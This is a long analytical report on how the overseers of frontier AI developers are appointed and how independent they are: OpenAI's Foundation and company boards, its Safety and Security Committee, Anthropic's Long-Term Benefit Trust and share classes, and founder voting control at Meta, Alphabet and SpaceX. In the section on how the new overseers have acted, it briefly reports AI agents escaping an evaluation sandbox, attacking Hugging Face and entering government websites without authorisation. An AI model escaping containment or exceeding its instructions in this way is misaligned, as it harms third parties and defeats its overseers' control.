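The Foundation formally oversees the company, but the two boards are mostly the same people. The Foundation has 11 directors, based on GeekWire's list from May 2026 and the three later appointments, with no further change announced by early October. Nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, while Kolter and Christiano do not. So when the Foundation's directors choose or assess the company's directors, most of them are choosing or assessing themselves.

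The conditions require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and its audit, pay and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors. But the company's board decides whether a director's relationships could compromise their judgment. The nominating committee is also part of the company's board, while the Foundation has the power to appoint the company's directors. The agreement does not require a similar committee at the Foundation or bar Altman from voting on new members of the Foundation's board.

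Selling shares to the public would not necessarily change this. If the Foundation kept its sole power to appoint directors, OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, which the exchange rules exempt from having an independent nominating committee. The promise to the attorneys general would then matter more than the exchange's rule.

The two states also wanted some Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board, but worded the condition differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two such directors within a year, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's agreement requires that, besides the chair, "at least one current [nonprofit] director" serve only on the nonprofit's board.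 Christiano counts if "current" means a director at the one-year deadline in late October 2026, but not if it means a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025.

Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors who oversee the company when to put the nonprofit's mission first.

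### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most direct power over what OpenAI releases, but at first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman and people who worked for him held six of its nine seats. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman and five OpenAI employees (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was still a member in August, when OpenAI announced that Kolter would join (OpenAI, 2024).

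In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employee members left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. The board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in the development and release of models.

The 2025 conditions kept these powers and added to them. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information given to its directors. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

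The attorneys general protected the committee's membership less than its authority. They named Kolter as the first chair but did not specify how the Foundation must choose his successor or the other members. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but it has no comparable duty when the membership changes. So a board on which Altman has one vote in 11 could weaken the committee by appointing more lenient members, without reducing any of its powers.

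### Co-option on the current boards

Co-option is the share of a board's seats held by directors who joined after the chief executive took office. The figure for OpenAI depends on whether Altman's tenure began in 2019, when he first became chief executive, or in November 2023, when he returned. D'Angelo, the only other current director from the earlier period, joined the board in 2018. The table shows co-option for both start dates. It counts Altman's own seat as not co-opted and the SSC as the four members from September 2024 plus Christiano.

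| Measure | Tenure from 2019 | Tenure from his return in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-option, Foundation board | 9/11 (82%) | 8/11 (73%) |
| Co-option, company board | 7/9 (78%) | 6/9 (67%) |
| Co-option, SSC | 4/5 (80%) | 4/5 (80%) |
| Non-co-opted independence, Foundation board | 1/11 (9%) | 2/11 (18%) |
| Tenure-weighted co-option, Foundation board | about 57% | about 46% |

Altman rejoined the Foundation's board after returning as chief executive, so his seat would count as co-opted under a literal reading of the definition, raising the board's co-option to 91% or 82%. The tenure-weighted figures are lower because D'Angelo accounts for about a third of the directors' combined years of service. These figures count Altman's service only since March 2024.

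Whichever date is used, co-option on both boards is well above the 47% average that Coles and colleagues found at listed companies, and non-co-opted independence on the Foundation's board is well below the 34% average they found. If the same pattern held at OpenAI, its board would probably be relatively lenient. But their results concern pay and dismissal at companies with public share prices, and nobody has tested whether co-option predicts how directors treat a dangerous product.

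Dating Altman's tenure from 2019 or from his return in November 2023 changes only Taylor's classification. Taylor joined the board as Altman returned, not afterwards, so the later date makes him a non-co-opted director. Yet among current directors, his appointment has the best-documented link to Altman. The 2019 date fits the purpose of the measure better here, because Altman was already negotiating over directors before he had his job back.

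Measuring co-option from the earlier date also shows how much the November settlement changed the board. Co-option was 1/6 (17%) when the board dismissed Altman and 2/3 (67%) when Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo took over. Measured from Altman's return, it was zero on the new board, as if he had played no part in choosing it.

### Helen Toner's vote

Toner, who joined in 2021, was the only co-opted director on the board that fired Altman. She voted to remove him, although the measure suggests she would be more reluctant than the others to oppose him. The four other directors besides Altman had all joined before he became chief executive. Three of them voted with Toner, and the fourth was Brockman, an ally of Altman's who lost his own seat.

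Her vote shows that a director's joining date reveals little about that individual. She joined a board on which most members had served since before Altman became chief executive, she worked elsewhere as a researcher, and she was interested in the company for its mission. Courthouse News reported her testimony that she saw the original nonprofit mission as "deeply related" to safety. The measure would have treated her the same as a close friend of Altman's who joined on the same day.

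The measure fit the board as a whole better, since a board with low co-option was willing to dismiss its chief executive. Still, this one dismissal neither confirms nor refutes the results of Coles and colleagues, who studied whether boards act on poor share returns. OpenAI had no listed shares, its business was growing fast, and the directors' complaint was about honesty.

Toner's case is also weak evidence of how the current co-opted directors will behave. When she joined the board, most of its members did not owe their seats to Altman's time in office. A sceptical newcomer to the current board would have far fewer such colleagues, and so less reason to force a vote they would expect to lose.

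### How the new overseers have acted

Critics of the restructuring doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers at all. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is the best evidence against that view. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the formal delays from the courtroom. Not For Private Gain quoted him as saying the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

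The testimony was public, and Kolter had first-hand knowledge, so it is reasonable to believe that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. It is hard to judge how much more, because Kolter did not identify the models in those passages or say how long the delays were. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

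A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not have to be stopped. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's disclosures, recounted that the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and that OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later.

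The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings before the attack. If nobody did, its members had no chance to object, however willing they were. If they knew and let the evaluations continue, they were partly responsible for the failure. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

OpenAI then slowed its work several times. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September. Later that month, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

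On 28 September OpenAI announced it would hold back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

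No public account credits the SSC with any of these decisions. The committee may have pressed for them privately, executives may have acted early because they expected it to refuse, or staff and management may have reached the decisions without it. The public record would be the same in each case, so the pauses show that OpenAI was willing to stop but not whether its overseers required it to.

They are also little help in predicting how the committee would behave in a dispute. By late September the danger was plain, and Altman was calling for the industry to slow down. Even overseers who stood to lose a lot personally by objecting would have supported a pause then. A more informative case would be a release that executives wanted and some committee members considered moderately risky. The two formal delays may have been such cases.

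Astra's first release could have been such a case. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news article drawing on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's. The article added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views. OpenAI had classed Astra's hacking capabilities as critical, but according to Not For Private Gain, it had not updated its safety framework to specify the safeguards such a model needs. The committee may have examined the improvised safeguards closely and found them adequate, but neither its reasoning nor any vote is public.

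A lack of resources may limit the committee as much as loyalty does. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and services it reasonably needs, so the committee could end up relying on people who work for the executives it oversees.

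Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests that the Foundation's leadership may not see much need for separate staff. Asked whether the nonprofit had people working on AI safety research, he said that the company does AI research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor chairs both boards, but in describing the nonprofit he left out the one committee that can overrule the company on safety. The question was about research, so his answer does not prove that he considers oversight unimportant.

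OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year, and the first is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when the SSC delayed releases, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and which staff support its work. The attorneys general's conditions do not explicitly require any of those details.

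## How Anthropic's trustees and directors are appointed

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) whose trustees elect directors to the company's board and have no financial stake in the company. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trust gives Anthropic a longer appointment chain than OpenAI has. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors and elect several directors. The full board oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's two boards overlap heavily, but none of Anthropic's publicly announced trustees were directors in October 2026, so they were not judging themselves when they judged the board.

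Anthropic changed parts of this chain when it sold shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Demand raised the price and the number of shares on sale but did not increase the public's share of control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), written as trading began on 19 November, described the same division of votes among founders, trust and public as earlier accounts of the October filing.

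### The first trustees

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. In 2023 it announced the finished structure and named five trustees, whom its board had chosen after a year of searching and interviewing. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

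Management had its greatest influence at this point. The company's leaders designed the trust with help from outside lawyers and academics, and a board that included the chief executive picked all five members. The announcement did not reveal who had suggested them or whom the board had turned down. A year of interviews is long enough to learn how a candidate thinks. The board was unlikely to choose anyone who believed that Anthropic should not be building advanced AI at all, however honest and capable.

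Somebody had to choose the first trustees, and no law required Anthropic to have any. The founders could have kept an ordinary board if they had wanted no opposition. That they created the trust suggests they wanted some restraint, at least in 2023, though it does not show how much they would accept in a dispute.

Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so every trustee and outside director joined after he did. Co-option, measured as the share of overseers who joined after the chief executive took office, therefore doesn't help an outsider judge their independence. For that, an outsider has to know who decides each appointment.

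### How trustees choose their successors

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This consultation could be anything from a check for conflicts of interest to interviews with the chief executive. Management has no vote, but an executive's lack of enthusiasm may be enough to block a candidate, as with nominating committees at listed companies.

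Anthropic has good reasons to want some say in who becomes a trustee. Trustees may learn confidential information, so a person with ties to a competitor would be a poor choice. They also advise the board and the company's leaders, so it helps if they can all work together. These reasons justify checking candidates for discretion and conflicts of interest, but they are weaker grounds for consulting executives about a candidate's judgment on AI risk, because the trustees may have to use that judgment against those executives.

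Shah still chaired the trust in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the prospectus. Later recruits include Cuéllar; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The prospectus provides for five trustees. Christiano has left, and none of these three recruits is an AI safety researcher.

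Bernanke's appointment shows why a trustee's standing matters as well as how the trustee is chosen. Anthropic noted that he won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for his work on banks and financial crises, and he does not need another board seat to secure his reputation. Like the high-status directors in Westphal and Khanna's survey, he probably risks less by objecting than someone still building a career would. However, his expertise is in economics, and he may need others to tell him when a model is dangerous.

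A one-year term makes renewal a constant concern, and the Chinese voting records suggest that this kind of concern discourages dissent. At Anthropic the other trustees decide on renewal, so a trustee has more reason to fear annoying them than annoying management. Within a year, a majority of trustees could drop a colleague they disagreed with, whether that was a critic of the company or someone who always sided with executives.

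The trust agreement would contain the rules for removing a trustee before the year is over. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement was not public and that the trust did not have to make public filings.

The trustees' clearest advantage is that they have no financial stake in the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of 241 million to 245 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some options. At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. If postponing a model lowered the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces but does not remove their personal interest. A trustee may still value the prestige of the post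 or the goodwill of people at the company.

### The directors the trust elected before the offering

The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which allows it to elect and remove certain directors. The share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the number of these directors would increase gradually. Anthropic promised in 2023 that they would be a majority of the board within four years.

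The trustees chose their first director, Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, in 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported the appointment of Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, on 13 February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, also joined the board in 2026.

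Those four people would fill four of the board's seven seats. By 7 October, though, Kreps was no longer a director, and loops listed one of the trust's four seats as vacant. The trust's directors then had three of the six votes, short of the majority they would have if all the seats in the charter were filled.

As loops read the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. During a vacancy like this, he could therefore decide the matter if all three trust-elected directors opposed a plan and the other three supported it. The trustees could regain their majority by filling the seat, so the delay put them at a disadvantage in any dispute that came up while it was empty.

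It is not known who first proposed any of these directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, publicly praised both Liddell and Narasimhan when they joined. In Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment, she called his experience rare for the board and compared his work on new medicines with the company's own work. Her remarks suggest that management had not opposed either appointment, but they are not evidence that she chose either man, because executives usually welcome new directors politely.

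### The seventh seat

The offering changed how directors are chosen. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that, under the prospectus, the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Most summaries say only that the trust elects four of the seven.

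The newsletter thezvi noted in a close reading of the prospectus that one Class T seat works differently from the others. The prospectus leaves room for an exception, since it describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove Class T directors.

The table compares the two arrangements. The names are those of the people in the seats in early October 2026.

| Seats | Directors in October | Before the offering | After the offering |
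|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | The trust elected them | The trust elects and removes them |
| 1 | Vacant | The trust elected this director | The trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent to appointment and removal |
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders elected them | Shareholders elect them, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
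| 1 | Yasmin Razavi, an investor | Preferred shareholders elected her | Shareholders elect this director, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |

The trust therefore now fills three seats on its own instead of four, and shares in the choice of a fourth. Investors also lost influence, because the founders' votes can now also decide the seat Anthropic created in 2023 to give its newer investors direct representation.

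Daniela Amodei was not a Class T director before the offering, because common shareholders had elected her. The Standard's account of the prospectus places her on the nominating committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes her as chair of the board. Neither counts her among the directors the trust elects. If an executive held the seventh seat, the trust would have a majority only in name, since its own choices would fill three seats and people from management or elected by the founders would fill four.

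Anthropic's president can sit on the nominating committee because controlled companies are exempt from the requirement that the committee be independent. The Standard reported that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust has the power to elect most of the board. That power therefore allows the president to help decide whether the trust's fourth nominee joins the board.

This veto could affect the choice even if the committee never used it. Suppose the trustees want a strict critic in the seventh seat. If the committee refuses, the seat stays empty and the other directors may split three to three. If the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the earlier charter survived the offering, the chief executive would then have the deciding vote. The trustees would therefore have good reason to nominate someone the founders could accept. The result would resemble the bargain in Hermalin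 and Weisbach's model.

A director whom both sides accept might still be useful, because a tie-breaker trusted by both could calm a serious disagreement. People in a dispute often choose a neutral arbitrator in the same way. The founders also cannot put their own candidate in the seat unless the trust nominates that person. Once appointed, the director has less need to please the trustees, who cannot remove the director on their own. This job security helps a fair-minded director but also protects one who proves too lenient.

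### The founders' vote

Anthropic's seven founders control the elections for the three board seats that the trust does not control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that the company has five classes of common stock and that the public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. Founder LLC holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares exist.

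Each founder who remains at Anthropic has one vote on how Founder LLC uses that share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the seven founders directs the LLC, so any four can outvote every other shareholder combined. Dario Amodei and his sister have two of the seven votes and need two more to elect a director.

This spreads power more widely than at a company with a single dominant founder, but management still holds it. The other founders have worked closely with Dario Amodei for years, and several would help elect the board that oversees him while reporting to him. But they also know the company well enough to notice a problem that a distant shareholder would miss, and senior colleagues do sometimes turn against a chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI.

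The Amodeis' share of the vote grows as other founders leave. If only three founders remained, the siblings would have two of the three votes and could direct all 50.1%. According to the Los Angeles Times, the special vote ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, which would require five of the seven to leave.

After the founder vote ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of the directors in a year. Companies have used such terms to slow hostile takeovers. The trust should then have more influence, without that vote to oppose it. thezvi expects this to happen only after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will become transformative. If so, the trustees will have the most influence only after the decisions they were appointed for have been made.

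The other classes of shares limit outside influence. Class N shares, which Anthropic designed mainly for business partners, normally have no vote, and thezvi lists Google and Amazon among their holders. Each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A large supplier or investor without votes can still give its opinion in private, as Microsoft's executives did over OpenAI's board in 2023.

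### What it would take to remove the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can act only by changing the board. If the trustees decided that he was ignoring a serious danger, the process would have several steps:

1. The trustees would explain their concerns to the three directors they elect. Those directors have legal duties to the company and may disagree.
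2. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could remove them and elect others.
3. The three new directors would need a fourth vote. They could try to persuade the seventh director or one of those whom shareholders had elected.
4. If none agreed, the trustees could try to replace the seventh director, but the nominating committee would have to consent.

Before the offering, the trustees did not need this consent. They could have replaced all four of their directors and, if the new ones agreed, had a majority on a full board. La Nación quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as warning that the trustees now "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors.

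After a successful vote, the dismissed chief executive would still have a vote on the Class F share for as long as he counted as a continuing founder, and the other founders could keep electing three directors. Staff might leave with him, a threat that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to use their majority because they believed the founders had stopped caring about safety.

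Removing directors could still do some good even if the vote failed. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report quickly when a director leaves, so investors and regulators would learn that something was wrong. Recorded dissent in China alerted investors in this way even when it didn't stop a proposal. Gadinis thinks the publicity of being a listed company could restrain Anthropic as much as other parts of its structure. This assumes the trustees would be willing to start a public fight, which would hurt them as well as the company.

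The directors elected by the trust have more influence over safety work than these numbers suggest. In October, both members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan, were directors the trust had elected. They are well placed to hear about problems before a dispute reaches a vote, although two part-time directors will rely heavily on what staff tell them.

### Changing or overriding the trust

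In 2023 Anthropic described its trust as an experiment that it might need to correct. It expected to make most changes by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

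*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, objected mainly to this failsafe. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. Without the exact voting thresholds, an outsider could not tell whether two or three large investors could meet them.

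loops later looked for the override in the company's charter and did not find it. The charter did allow the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust against its will had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. This answers part of the 2024 criticism, since shareholders could not simply vote the trust's rights out of the charter. It does not show how strong the trust is, because the failsafe Anthropic announced would work through the other document.

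According to thezvi, the prospectus lets the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees who are not founders can vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which have no economic value. The number of votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares expire when the founders' Class F share does.

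If this reading is correct, the main threat to the trust has moved from outside investors to people inside the company. Amazon, Google and public shareholders would have trouble overruling the trust without the founders, which protects it from commercial pressure. But the founders are executives overseen by the trust's directors, and the other voters they would need to overrule the trust are people they hire, pay and promote.

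Employees could nevertheless be a serious obstacle for the founders. Those with the most Class E votes have pledged the most to charity, and some joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. They might side with the trustees if the company abandoned a safety commitment, but they might also support leaders they know and like over trustees they have never met.

Without a way to override the trust, trustees who became careless or hostile to the company's purpose might stay for decades, so having one is not a defect in itself. Giving an outsider, such as a court or public official, a part in the decision would provide a remedy without giving most of the power to the people being overseen, but Anthropic would have to accept that outsider's mistakes.

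The override can also weaken the trustees even if no one uses it, because trustees who expect to be overridden may save their influence for a clearer case.

The Standard reported that Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, leaves them wide discretion to decide what benefits the public. The provisions therefore give less protection than a body that can replace directors who use that discretion badly.

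### The dispute over the trust's record

Critics have also complained about how the trustees use their power, including that they filled seats slowly. The first trustees took office in 2023, and the trust still had an empty seat in October 2026. The process was still within the four-year limit Anthropic had set for giving the trust a majority. The earlier milestones marked when the trustees could first appoint someone rather than when they had to. Taking several months to find a good director is also normal.

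During the delay, each unfilled seat left a larger share of the board's votes with directors whom the trust had not elected. An empty seat is most harmful when a dispute is already under way. The trustees could reduce that risk with little effort by keeping a list of candidates ready.

The directors Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all made their careers in business, though Liddell also spent some time in government. None is an AI safety specialist. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay, describes Anthropic's governance as weak and opaque and complains that at least one of the trust's directors had no visible focus on catastrophic risk. thezvi, more mildly, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

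Anthropic justifies Narasimhan's appointment by saying that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant because a drug company has to decide whether the evidence for a product's safety is good enough while delay costs it money, and its chief executive hears from scientists who disagree. Hastings has led a large technology company through rapid growth, and Liddell knows how a government and a listed company work. A board made up only of safety researchers would lack these skills.

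Still, directors who cannot judge a model's dangers for themselves must rely on someone else's estimate, which at Anthropic will often come from the executives or their staff. Even an independent director, with no shares, no friends at the company and no wish for another term, may approve a dangerous release because the briefing made it sound safe. OpenAI's safety committee looks stronger on this point, since Zico Kolter and Christiano are both AI researchers. However, its members come from a board on which Altman has a vote.

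Anthropic's defenders reply that the trustees hold no equity, receive safety reports and can replace most of the board. The point about equity is well supported and important. The reports give trustees information to act on, but the company writes them, and a trust with five part-time members needs its own expert advice to notice what a report has left out. The claim about replacing most of the board was stronger before the offering gave the nominating committee a veto over the seventh seat.

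*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) also argues, in the founders' favor, that keeping control from public shareholders could protect long-term research from demands for faster profits. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The chief executive of an ordinary listed company might lose their job for doing that. Anthropic's founders can be more cautious than their shareholders would like, and the trust does not need to oppose them when they are.

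The trust matters most when the founders are less cautious than they should be, and there is little public evidence of how the trustees act in that situation. According to a report attributed to the Financial Times, trustees urged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If the report is accurate, the trustees were following individual models and were willing to give advice on a commercially important one. It would not show that they overcame resistance, because executives worried about the model's abilities may already have favoured a limited release. In that case, the trustees risked nothing by giving the advice, and it changed little.

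Better evidence would be the company changing its plan after the trustees and executives disagreed, or the trustees replacing a director who had been too lenient. The appointment to the seventh seat may provide a test sooner. If the trustees nominate someone who has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety decisions and the committee consents, the founders will have accepted an overseer they could have refused.

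## Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX: founder votes and company-made councils

Anthropic's founders have to agree on how to use their shared vote. Mark Zuckerberg alone has a majority of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Each is also the chief executive his board oversees. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, two founders have a majority between them, but neither is chief executive.

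### How 13.5% of the shares becomes 60.8% of the votes

Many technology companies have two main classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different voting power. At Meta, a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. The public buys Class A, and Zuckerberg has kept nearly all of Class B. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the numbers for 1 April.

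| | Zuckerberg (millions) | All shareholders (millions) | Zuckerberg's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 0.6 | 2,196.0 | 0.03% |
| Class B shares | 341.8 | 342.4 | 99.8% |
| All shares | 342.5 | 2,538.4 | 13.5% |
| Votes (Class A + 10 × Class B) | 3,418.9 | 5,619.8 | 60.8% |

The same calculation gives the smallest stake that would keep him in control. If a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote:

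Founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

This exceeds 50% when s is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his shares and still elect every director, assuming the shares he sold became ordinary Class A shares, as sold shares usually do.

At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May, the Class B shares present had nearly twice as many votes as the Class A shares present (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg could have elected a director with about 66% of the vote even if every Class A shareholder there had been opposed.

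### What Meta's nominating committee can decide

As a controlled company, Meta does not need an independent board majority or an independent nominating committee, but it has chosen to have both. Four formally independent directors (Peggy Alford, John Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu) recommend nominees, and the full board cannot nominate anyone they have not recommended. On paper, this is stricter than the exchanges require of ordinary companies.

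However, the four serve one-year terms, and Zuckerberg's votes decide whether they return. Their committee also accepts suggestions from management. If they want a director he would dislike, they have to ask him to elect that person, so they may drop the name without his objecting. The committee is still of some use because it can turn down a candidate he suggests. He would then have to give up on the candidate or publicly override the committee, for instance by proposing his own candidate as a shareholder.

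Zuckerberg can replace directors at an annual meeting, and under Delaware's ordinary rule a majority of the votes can also remove a director mid-term. Meta's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, gives some protection to directors on the audit and privacy committee, which also oversees whether generative AI products comply with the rules. The settlement sets independence requirements for the committee, and only the nominating committee can recommend adding or removing the audit and privacy committee's members. Those members still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board.

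Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so seven of the twelve directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. He could then elect directors who would reinstate him, and the current directors would know that before they voted.

Zuckerberg's influence could also outlast his voting majority. If Class B shares fall below half of the votes, Meta's directors will move to staggered three-year terms, and only the board will be able to fill vacancies. Outside shareholders would then need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors he had elected.

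### Earlier ties to Zuckerberg and Meta

All eleven outside directors Meta nominated in 2026 are formally independent. Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and his wife, until 2019, the year she joined Meta's board. She still counts as independent because the organisation is separate from Meta. She has since held senior jobs at PayPal and eBay, so the tie may matter less now.

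Charlie Songhurst, a technology investor, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, advised Meta as members of the Meta Advisory Group before joining its board in 2024 and 2025. Songhurst now chairs the board's risk and strategy committee. An advisory group lets management see how people think before anyone offers them a board seat. This is a sensible way to find good directors, but it can also screen out difficult ones.

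Dina Powell McCormick moved from Meta's board to the management it oversees. She became a director in 2025, left the board that December and became president and vice chairman in 2026. Fidji Simo made a similar move at OpenAI.

Most of Meta's longer-serving outside directors received $500,000 to $650,000 in cash and shares for 2025. Newer ones received shares worth $1.5 million to $1.7 million, some of which they earn over four years if they stay on the board. Powell McCormick gave up 2,037 unearned shares when she left. The money is trivial to someone as rich as Collison, but it could make another director more careful about keeping the seat.

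A director can also depend on Meta's business. Meta paid the chipmaker Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's audit committee as an independent director. The payments were between 3% and 4% of Broadcom's revenue. The New York Stock Exchange's 2% limit would have disqualified him as independent, but Meta is listed on Nasdaq, where the limit is 5%. Tan left the board in May 2026.

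### Founders who oversee a hired chief executive

Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet. Alphabet (2026) nominated ten directors for its June meeting, including both founders and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and shareholders elected all ten. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require each director to win a majority of the votes present. The company has a nominating committee, but Page and Brin together can decide every seat and, under Delaware's ordinary rule, remove directors. If they disagree, other shareholders could decide the result.

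John Doerr and Ram Shriram have the clearest earlier ties to the founders of anyone on this board. Both were early investors in Google and have been directors since the 1990s.

Pichai cannot elect his own overseers. He answers to the two founders, who know the business well and have enough votes to change the board if it is too lenient with him. This may make oversight of the chief executive stronger than at a company with thousands of small shareholders. But it does little to restrain the founders, and Brin has returned to work on Google's AI models, so he now helps oversee work he takes part in.

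### Why only Musk can dismiss Musk

SpaceX's Class B shares also have ten votes each, but their holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. investingLive (2026) reported that Musk held 93.6% of this class before the company went public in June 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of all votes after the offering at about 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares they were allowed, which they did.

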